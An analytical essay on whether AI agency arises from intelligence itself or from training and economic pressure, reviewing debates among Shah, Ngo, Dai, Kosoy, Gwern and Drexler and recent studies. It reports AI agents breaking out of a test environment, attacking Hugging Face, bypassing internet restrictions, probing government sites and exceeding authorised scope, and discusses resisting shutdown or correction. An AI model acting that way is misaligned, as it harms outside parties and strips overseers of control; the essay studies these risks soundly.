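Long episodes would avoid this problem, but training an AI as a chief executive by the usual method would then require letting it run companies from beginning to end many times and waiting for the results. Shah concluded that such an AI would probably need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. He later partly changed his mind. In a discussion of a review of his essay on coherence, he said that deep reinforcement learning now seemed more likely to lead to AGI than he had thought, which made powerful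 systems more likely to be goal-directed.

### Imitating an agent and understanding the world

Shah had suggested making an agent that is not goal-directed by having it imitate a person. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on these essays, doubted this would work if the person is goal-directed. The imitator would have to predict what she would do in situations missing from its training data, and Dai didn't see how it could do that without performing the same sort of computation as she does. Suppose an AI learns from the records of a warehouse manager, and one day a flood closes the only road. Nothing in the records covers this, so to act as she would, the AI has to work out how to get the parcels delivered.

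Shah accepted that an imitator of humans would be as goal-directed as humans are, but he thought that a goal adopted from someone else was a different kind of goal. If a manager starts caring about cost instead of speed, and her assistant changes with her, the assistant was never really directed at speed. An assistant that is unsure what she wants also has less reason to resist being switched off. Another commenter pointed out that this describes a system that keeps learning from her. A network that stopped learning after training would probably keep pursuing speed.

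Dai's argument matters for Ngo's third premise. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and it is full of people making and adapting plans. Training a model to predict this text selects for an ability to work out what a planner will do next, even though nobody rewards the model for reaching any outcome. This does not amount to giving the model aims of its own, but it makes the claim that "answering questions need not select for agency" harder to maintain.

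Vanessa Kosoy reached a stronger conclusion in an exchange with Shah beneath her review of his essay on coherence. Shah had argued that the ability to plan doesn't imply goal-directedness. Google Maps plans routes, yet it doesn't try to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. A more advanced AI might likewise find plans that a person can carry out to get what they want.

Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model its makers gave it, whereas she was talking about generally intelligent systems, which build sophisticated models of the world from very little initial information. She argued that such a model implies that resources and survival are useful, so convergent instrumental goals follow. She suspected that this applied even to an AI that only solves mathematical problems, since it would have to build models of how mathematical objects behave. She also didn't think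 it would help much to have a person carry out the AI's plans, because a person who followed a plan without understanding it would just be an extension of the AI, and if they did understand it, they might as well let the AI carry it out.

Kosoy is right that Google Maps is weak evidence about general systems. But moving from a model of the world to instrumental goals requires assuming that the system already has a goal. A military historian may know exactly why a general should have seized the bridges without having any military goals. Kosoy's point about execution is more worrying, because it doesn't require the AI to have aims. If people ask a very capable planner for the most effective plan and follow it blindly, the plan may include gaining power whenever that helps.

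### What language models had before anyone trained them to act

Developers now build language models in two main phases. Pretraining on text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Earlier post-training relied largely on examples and people's preferences between answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers moved on to reinforcement learning in changing environments, where a model uses tools and takes many steps. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of this work, reinforcement learning turns a model "from a passive imitator into an active explorer".

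This sequence comes close to an experimental test of Ngo's argument. Base models should have little agency and trained agents much more if agency requires selection, but capable base models should already have it if it comes with intelligence.

Some base models plan on a small scale. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for internal representations of a word that a model had not yet written. They counted these as planning only if they both caused the word and shaped the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 family, this ability grew with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

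*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares a small model, Gemma-2-2B, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The base version solved every task on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. In many cases the base version was also planning, but failed because it was preparing a second, wrong continuation as well. In this model, tuning seems to have improved the choice between plans more than it introduced planning.

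A system can also have the information for a plan without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines what happens when a model moves from one line of verse to the next. Larger models represented information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but most of them, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, didn't rely on it there and kept using the last word of the previous line. This is a minor version of the gap in Kosoy's argument between representing something useful for a plan and acting on it.

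Completing a whole task is better evidence of agency than choosing a rhyme a few words ahead. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models as agents without changing their weights. They gave each model the first few steps of another agent's work record and let it continue the text. Whenever the model wrote a command, a program ran it and added the result to the record. A model got one short hint if it tried to finish before editing anything or kept repeating an action.

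On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, six open base models solved between 4 and 39 per cent of tasks per attempt, depending on the model and the surrounding software. The weaker models were inconsistent. Under one setup, Qwen3-30B solved 7 per cent of tasks per attempt and about 24 per cent at least once in eight attempts, but it solved no task all eight times.

Qin and colleagues also tested a model of their own, with 30 billion parameters, at successive stages of pretraining:

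| End of stage | What the stage added | Tasks solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | better text, including questions with answers and instructions | 10.15% |
| 3 | records resembling agents' work; longer texts | 27.30% |
| 4 | more such records; longer texts still | 29.95% |
| 5 | more such records; the longest texts | 30.65% |

The success rate nearly tripled when records of agents' work were added to the training data, as Ngo's argument predicts. But the same stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and a repair task can easily fill that much space. These figures don't show how much each change contributed. The model had already succeeded 10 per cent of the time at the end of stage 2, before it had seen any such records. It may have learned enough from ordinary text to continue what another agent had started, which is the kind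 of imitation Dai had in mind.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developers' report on a new base model, gives more direct evidence on the third premise. The developers had trained an early version of the model on difficult reasoning problems but not on tool use. They gave this version and a rival base model from the Qwen family the same introductory training as agents, and the AliceAI version did substantially worse on most tests of agentic ability. Adding examples of tool use to its pretraining closed much of the gap and made later reinforcement learning more stable and more successful. Because the rival differed in many other ways, the comparison between the AliceAI versions with and without these examples is more informative. It suggests that training on hard reasoning problems does not teach a model everything it needs to act as an agent.

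### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning selects directly for results. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, asked which part of an agent's behaviour it improves. They compared agents trained only to copy demonstrations with agents that had also had reinforcement learning, and had one begin a task and another finish it. An agent's success rate is then

success = A × C

where A is how often the first agent reaches a position from which the task can be finished, and C is how often the second agent finishes it from there. Suppose the copying agent reaches such a position in 10 runs out of 100 and finishes 30 per cent of them, while the other reaches it in 60 and finishes half. They succeed 3 and 30 times. If the copying agent starts and the other takes over, the result is only 5, so most of the gain comes from the early steps.

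The numbers are invented, but the real results were similar in one respect. In a simulated household with tasks such as cooking a piece of beef and putting it on the table, agents with reinforcement learning got to within two actions of success about six times as often as those without it. They were also better at finishing from identical positions. A better planner would be expected to reach a good position early, but well-practised habits could also explain this, because the tasks were short and of only six types.

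Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mainly makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reviews this dispute and proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model can take an exponential number of trials. To see why the base model matters, suppose a task needs ten correct actions in a row and gives a reward only at the end. A base model that gets each action right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), which gives training plenty of successes to reinforce. At 10 per cent, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so training has almost no successes to reinforce.

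This changes Ngo's second premise slightly. Selection can strengthen only behaviors that a system already shows at least occasionally, and a more knowledgeable system has more of these. This also helps explain why Shah's 2019 doubts are less convincing now. He was considering agents that learned each task almost from nothing, whereas a language model already knows what a company is before it receives its first reward.

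### Telling selection from emergence

All these studies measure success at tasks, but a model that repairs more software after training may not have any new goals. Everitt and colleagues' measure, which accounts for differences in ability, could help if applied to the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

To separate selection from emergence, researchers would have to raise a system's intelligence without rewarding agency and see whether agency appears anyway. Language models are poorly suited to this test because their training text already contains so many agents. Ngo's advanced physics model would be better. If larger and larger weather models began to account for their own effect on the world, or to influence the measurements engineers used to score them, that would be strong evidence for convergent rationality, equivalent to Krueger's classifier replacing its photographs.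 If they only became better at forecasting, that would support Ngo's view.

For language models, researchers could adapt the design of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). Its experiments set how often a model produces a chosen sentence before reinforcement learning starts, for instance by training it to do so 20 per cent of the time. Researchers could do the same with a habit such as collecting access to extra accounts. They could prepare one model that does this often, one that does it rarely and one that almost never does, then train all three on tasks where the habit brings no advantage. If selection drives such habits, this one should not grow in any of the models, except by chance or as a side effect of something useful. If it grew in all three as they became more capable, selection for the habit itself could not be the reason.

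According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic is unsure whether post-training also gives the model goals and agency of its own, separate from the character's, and thinks that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like characters. Another test would be to have a trained agent play someone with quite different aims. If it pursued those aims just as effectively and dropped its former ones, its agency would seem to come from the character it was imitating, as Shah thought an imitator's would. If it kept returning to the aims that had earned reward, whatever character it was playing, training would have given it something that imitation doesn't explain.

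## Whether economic pressure produces agency

Developers decide what training rewards. If agency develops only where training selects for it, then whether AI systems become agents depends largely on what developers want from them. Shah and Ngo both expected developers to want agents, because agents would be more useful. The argument has four premises:

1. Several training methods could produce very capable AI, and some would make it more agentic than others.
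2. More agentic systems are more useful.
3. Developers choose between methods mainly by how useful the results are.
4. The dangers of agents do not show in time to deter developers.

If all four premises hold, developers will tend to pick the methods that produce agents. Ngo made nearly this argument in his 2020 report. He thought it very uncertain which methods would work best, but expected that if several worked, economic pressure would favour the most agentic results. He put the last premise in brackets, assuming that alignment problems (failures to make AI do what people intend) would not become serious until AGI was close. That premise deserves more prominence, because a developer who saw the danger early might choose other methods.

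The argument would hold even if intelligence alone never produced agency, so it does not depend on convergent rationality. But it assumes that developers can choose whether to build agents. If only one method works and that method produces agents, developers will get agents whether they want them or not.

### Why an agent might be worth more

In his January 2019 essay on whether people would build goal-directed agents, Shah gave two arguments from economic efficiency. One is that people want powerful AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural for them to build AI that pursues goals too. Shah noted that this shows only that a person and an AI together should pursue a goal. For example, a driver with a navigation program gets where she wants to go, although only she cares about arriving. But if the AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will probably do best to leave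 most decisions to it, and the AI's part of the work may then look goal-directed.

The other argument is that a system pursuing a goal can find methods nobody has thought of. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. A program that only copied strong players would have been very unlikely to choose it, but AlphaGo evaluated moves by whether they led to a win. Shah considered this a good argument, since goal pursuit is one of the few known ways to get AI to outperform people. He still wanted researchers to look for other ways. For example, an AI might learn how people reason and then reason the same way for much longer than a person could.

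Ngo added that the benefit grows with the breadth of the task. Developers can't train a system for every situation in a broad task, so they gain more from one that can work out for itself how to reach its goal. He compared a system that answers questions accurately with one that has the goal of helping its users understand the world. If a student asks the wrong question about a bridge design, an accurate answer may not help her understand it, while a system with the broader goal might point out the mistake behind her question.

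Some people also argued that having a goal makes a system more predictable. For example, nobody can predict which moves Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, will play against an amateur, but anyone can safely predict that he will win. Shah found this a puzzling reason to build goal-directed agents, because if such agents tend to cause catastrophes, being able to predict those catastrophes does little to justify building them. He also expected people to know enough about any real system to predict more of its behaviour than they could from its goal alone.

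The writer Gwern had made a more sweeping case in an earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI would and should take the form of tools. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best by some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action.

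Gwern's economic objection is that people are slow. Suppose a person takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision and the AI takes up the rest. If engineers make the AI s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a human supervisor accounts for a fraction h of a system's delay, faster software can never make the whole system more than 1/h times as fast. In a stock-trading system where the supervisor accounts for half the delay, the limit is twice the original speed. A rival without a supervisor has no such limit. People may also add errors. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

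Gwern also claimed that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. The essay's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and just give information, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. But the proof compares ideal systems and, as Gwern acknowledged, assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. A real agent with a limited training budget might use much of it learning to act.

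One critic of the essay replied that the two kinds of system would specialise. On this view, most of a system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict fixed data, and agents can then use that model. Today's language-model agents partly support this view, because they get much of their knowledge from pretraining on text. But developers have also found it worthwhile to train them in how to act, as Gwern would expect.

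Drexler disputed the premise that agents are more useful, claiming in his 2019 report that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what a collection of AI services could provide. He also claimed that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He distinguished taking part in a process from guiding or monitoring it, and argued that human oversight can be a source of value.

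The formula above gives Drexler some support. A person who spends ten minutes each morning approving an AI's plan for the next 24 hours takes up 0.7 per cent of that time, so removing her saves very little. The pressure to do without people is therefore strong in high-speed trading and much weaker in strategy, unless the AI's strategic judgement is so good that consulting a person makes the decisions worse. A commenter on Drexler's work raised a different objection, that services might supply everything a productive economy needs, but someone who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that earned it with almost no supervision.

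Hardly anyone has measured how much more an agent is worth than a tool. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, last edited in July 2024, gives no figure. Its one-sentence answer is that systems that pursue preferences seem likely to be commercially desirable in many cases. RAND, an American research institute, models two extreme cases: a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which AI systems can perform tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Modeling these extremes can clarify what is at stake, but it can't show how much a company would gain today by choosing an agent over a tool.

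### Why the cause matters

If superintelligent AI were mathematically guaranteed to pursue a goal, the only way to make it safe would be to give it a good one. Shah had first worked on AI safety with this in mind, trying to infer people's values from their behaviour. But if AI will have goals because people choose to build it that way, researchers can also design systems that do the same work without being goal-directed, and try to persuade developers to build those instead.

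A commenter on Shah's essay about coherence had always thought of the problem in terms of incentives. Even if one group learned to build useful AI without goals, others would still have a reason to build agents, and the commenter considered this the more pressing problem. This is a serious objection to relying on a new design alone, since a safe design protects people only if those who would otherwise build dangerous systems adopt it, or if it helps defend against those systems.

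Another commenter doubted that steering developers away from agents would help. If someone is going to build a dangerous AI before researchers have solved the safety problem, it may be better for the first visibly dangerous one to be an agent. The commenter expected such an agent to be fairly weak, so it would give people a warning without causing a catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a warning, and OpenAI changed its plans after it.

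Developers may also have less choice than Shah's remedies require. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If this is right, developers who want less agency will have to change what they train for, and may have to give up some performance.

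### Designs that stop short of an agent

Shah's simplest alternative was an AI that plans only one day ahead. Each day a person decides what it should do, and it works out how to do that by evening. It could be extremely useful without having any long-term goal. Shah did not claim it would be safe, and thought very powerful planning over a single day probably wouldn't be. The earlier example of the warehouse robot supports his caution. Taking over the second machine would leave the robot 36 parcels ahead after 24 hours, so a one-day limit would not remove its reason to take over the machine.

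Shah also suggested corrigible systems, which let people correct them, shut them down or change their task, and don't deceive anyone to prevent this. A corrigible robot would stop when its manager told it to, even with parcels still waiting. He thought such a system could be extremely powerful without being goal-directed over the long term, but added that "corrigible" and "goal-directed" were both vague enough to leave room for doubt.

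The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a more exact procedure in *Approval directed agents*. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't need a long-term goal, because any concern for the future comes from Hugh's judgement. If Hugh would disapprove of taking over the second machine, Arthur leaves it alone, however many parcels the takeover would deliver.

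One commenter argued that Hugh can correct Arthur's mistakes as they happen, whereas a final goal has to be right in advance to be safe. Hugh may therefore need to be only slightly more intelligent than Arthur, provided that Arthur has no information hidden from him. Wei Dai, who had questioned Shah's proposal to imitate people, warned that by searching for the action with the highest estimated rating, Arthur may find one that exploits a flaw in Hugh's judgement or in the estimate. An AI that only predicts what Hugh would do himself is less likely to go wrong in this way, because people seldom consider such extreme options, but it would also be less likely to find good options that people overlook, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

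Drexler's services have limited tasks as well as limited planning. In a 2018 talk, Drexler described AI systems as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources", and Sotala (2020) adds that the results are bounded too. Superintelligent translation is a service by this definition because the translator's job ends when it delivers the text, though it may need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science.

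Long projects would then require several services. Shah imagined one that spends an hour planning and another that spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Together they might pursue a goal for months, even though no single service would have one lasting more than an hour. Drexler recognised this problem in his report and called for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his general model fitted current AI quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

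Ngo mentioned one more technique, quantilisation. A quantiliser might pick at random from the best tenth of the actions a person could plausibly have taken, rather than take the action that scores best. This makes an extreme action unlikely. He thought that a lack of clarity about agency had held back work of this kind. He also believed that most safety researchers would want to build less agentic AGI first and use it to help make later, more agentic systems safe. That plan requires the less agentic systems to be good enough at research and other developers not to build powerful agents in the meantime.

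### Competition and human error

Dai set out his main objections under the last of Shah's four essays. He was about equally pessimistic about AI with goals and AI without them, and wanted Shah to acknowledge the advantages of goal-directed agents.

Dai argued that agents have the advantage of being efficient "for free", while anyone who designs an alternative has to make it both safe and efficient. Competition may then push the design back towards an agent. For example, a company whose AI plans one day ahead may lose customers to a rival whose AI plans a month ahead, and respond by extending its own AI's limit to a week and later to a month. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so an alternative doesn't have to match its apparent performance. He conceded that people might build the dangerous system anyway, because they underestimated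 the chance of a catastrophe or were racing each other. He hoped researchers could convince "all the relevant actors" of the danger, but said Dai's point had still changed his view significantly.

Another commenter described the same pressure on armed forces. Remotely piloted drones use a lot of radio bandwidth and depend on satellites that an enemy can jam. Their operators are expensive, bored and prone to accidents, and air combat is already close to the limit of human reaction times. The commenter saw armed forces moving people from "in the loop", where they must approve each attack, to "on the loop", where they can only step in to stop one. Trading firms had similar reasons to remove people and kept doing so despite the danger. Knight Capital, for example, lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault.

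Dai's objection about human error applies to any design that keeps people in charge. People's values drift, others can manipulate or corrupt those values, and people struggle to cooperate when they can't check each other's intentions. An agent with a good goal might avoid these problems. A group could build such an agent together and verify that it represented their combined values, which would let them cooperate more closely than people normally can.

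Shah replied that the goal has to come from people, so it would include their errors. Dai suggested that the goal could refer to what idealised people would want. When Shah asked why real people in charge of an AI couldn't defer to the same ideal, Dai answered that someone might corrupt them before they could. Shah accepted this, and agreed that an agent with such a goal could solve problems that other designs might not. But Dai's solution works only if engineers can give an AI exactly the goal they choose. Modern training doesn't guarantee this, and an agent that learned a slightly different goal would protect that goal from correction just as firmly.

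Dai also pointed out that researchers already had theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them prove that a design was safe. Nobody had a comparable theory of corrigible systems, or even knew whether one was possible. Shah strongly agreed that this lack of understanding was the biggest drawback of building AI without goals. But he didn't think there was time for a formal solution, and expected an informal one to be enough.

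### Who bears the loss

An invented example shows how the disagreement between Dai and Shah could turn out either way. Suppose an agent is worth 100 to a developer but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 500, while a tool is worth 80 and has no such risk. The result depends on how much of the loss falls on the developer, how likely the developer thinks it is, and what rivals do:

| Developer's situation | Value of the agent | Value of the tool | Better choice |
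|---|---|---|---|
| bears the whole loss | 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 | 80 | tool |
| bears a tenth of the loss | 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 95 | 80 | agent |
| bears the whole loss but puts the chance at 2 per cent | 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 90 | 80 | agent |
| bears the whole loss, but rivals sell agents and half the tool's value disappears | 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 | 40 | agent |

For society, the tool is the better choice in the first three cases. Shah's reply to Dai describes the developer in the first case, and his concessions cover the last two. With these numbers, the developer will prefer the agent if it would bear less than 40 per cent of the loss, or if it would bear the whole loss but puts the chance of the loss below 4 per cent. Laws that made developers pay for more of the harm could change the choice in the second case, and better evidence about the risk could change it in the third. In the last case,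 a careful developer who knows the true risk still builds the agent, so only an agreement or rule that also binds its rivals would help.

Shah told AI Impacts in August 2019 that institutions developing AI were likely to be careful, since extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else. He also expected AI to fail in smaller ways first, which challenges the premise that the dangers won't show in time. He thought researchers would then fix the underlying problem instead of patching it and carrying on.

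Shah's example was unfair treatment by AI systems, which had prompted much research. Companies had kept the systems in use in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example gives some reason to expect researchers to respond to a visible problem, but much less reason to expect companies to stop selling a profitable system while they do.

### Shah's change of view

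Shah expected economic efficiency to lead to goal-directed systems by default, but thought this was "not set in stone". In the discussion of Kosoy's review, he said he had come to think such systems more likely because deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) now seemed a more promising route to AGI. He still thought it unclear whether this approach would produce goal-directed systems.

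Kosoy read Shah's essays as saying that the best way to make AI safe was to avoid goal-directedness. Shah replied that he might have believed this when he wrote them but certainly no longer did. He agreed that people will want AI that chooses actions for their long-term consequences. He thought it plausible, but not necessary, that the AI would also carry out those actions by itself.

The change mainly affects the premise that several methods could work. If reinforcement learning is the most practical route to very capable AI, developers have fewer alternatives, and each is likely to cost more. He had already leaned this way in his interview with AI Impacts, where he gave a 70 per cent chance that AGI would be a mesa-optimiser (a trained system that runs its own search) if it arrived within about two decades through roughly current techniques.

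### What developers have built

Developers have since deliberately built AI agents and sold them as agents. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define these as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments "to achieve goals on behalf of principals" (the people or organisations that use them), and note that various agents of this kind are already available. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same explanation as Ngo, that companies make AI agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense.

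*Agentic Inequality* (2025) strengthens Dai's argument about competition by distinguishing agents from tools. A tool mainly increases what its user can do, but an agent acts on its user's behalf, and many agents can work at once and compete directly with other people's agents. A better tool would therefore be little help to someone who has to negotiate against a thousand agents.

The agents can also handle longer tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the figure for Claude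 Opus 4.5 might be nearer 256 minutes, which would still be more than 70 times GPT-4's.

By May 2026, METR could only establish that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A long time horizon is evidence of planning and flexibility, but it doesn't show how far ahead a system's own goals reach, since a model could finish a 16-hour task without having any goals about what happens afterwards.

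There is less evidence that the agents' extra usefulness has reached customers. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study of software developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

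OpenAI's agents also still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). None of these studies compares agents with equally capable tools, so they don't settle the dispute between Gwern and Drexler. They suggest that companies are adopting agents faster than they can show a profit from them. That may be enough for the economic argument, since developers act on what they expect to be useful. An unproven benefit also leaves more room to persuade developers than a large, proven one would.

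Drexler had never ruled out dangerous superintelligent agents. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he accepted that, even on his own model, they might arise quite easily, "and perhaps unavoidably". He had meant to add to the concern about agents, not to replace it.

### When the dangers showed

Gwern conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but wrote that "the pressure will always be there". Events at OpenAI in 2026 tested this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. Less than a week after that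 date, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced it to a 20 September incident in which an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said that the pause covered all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and that it would resume training only once it was confident it had further safeguards.

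OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

These decisions count against the premise that the dangers do not show in time, at least for dangers of this size. They also fit Shah's prediction that AI would fail in smaller ways first and that developers would respond. But the August pause was short, and the stated condition for ending the September pause was better safeguards, not a less agentic design. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Developers would therefore probably correct this fault even if they cared only about usefulness. They have much less commercial reason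 to give up agents that follow instructions in every test.
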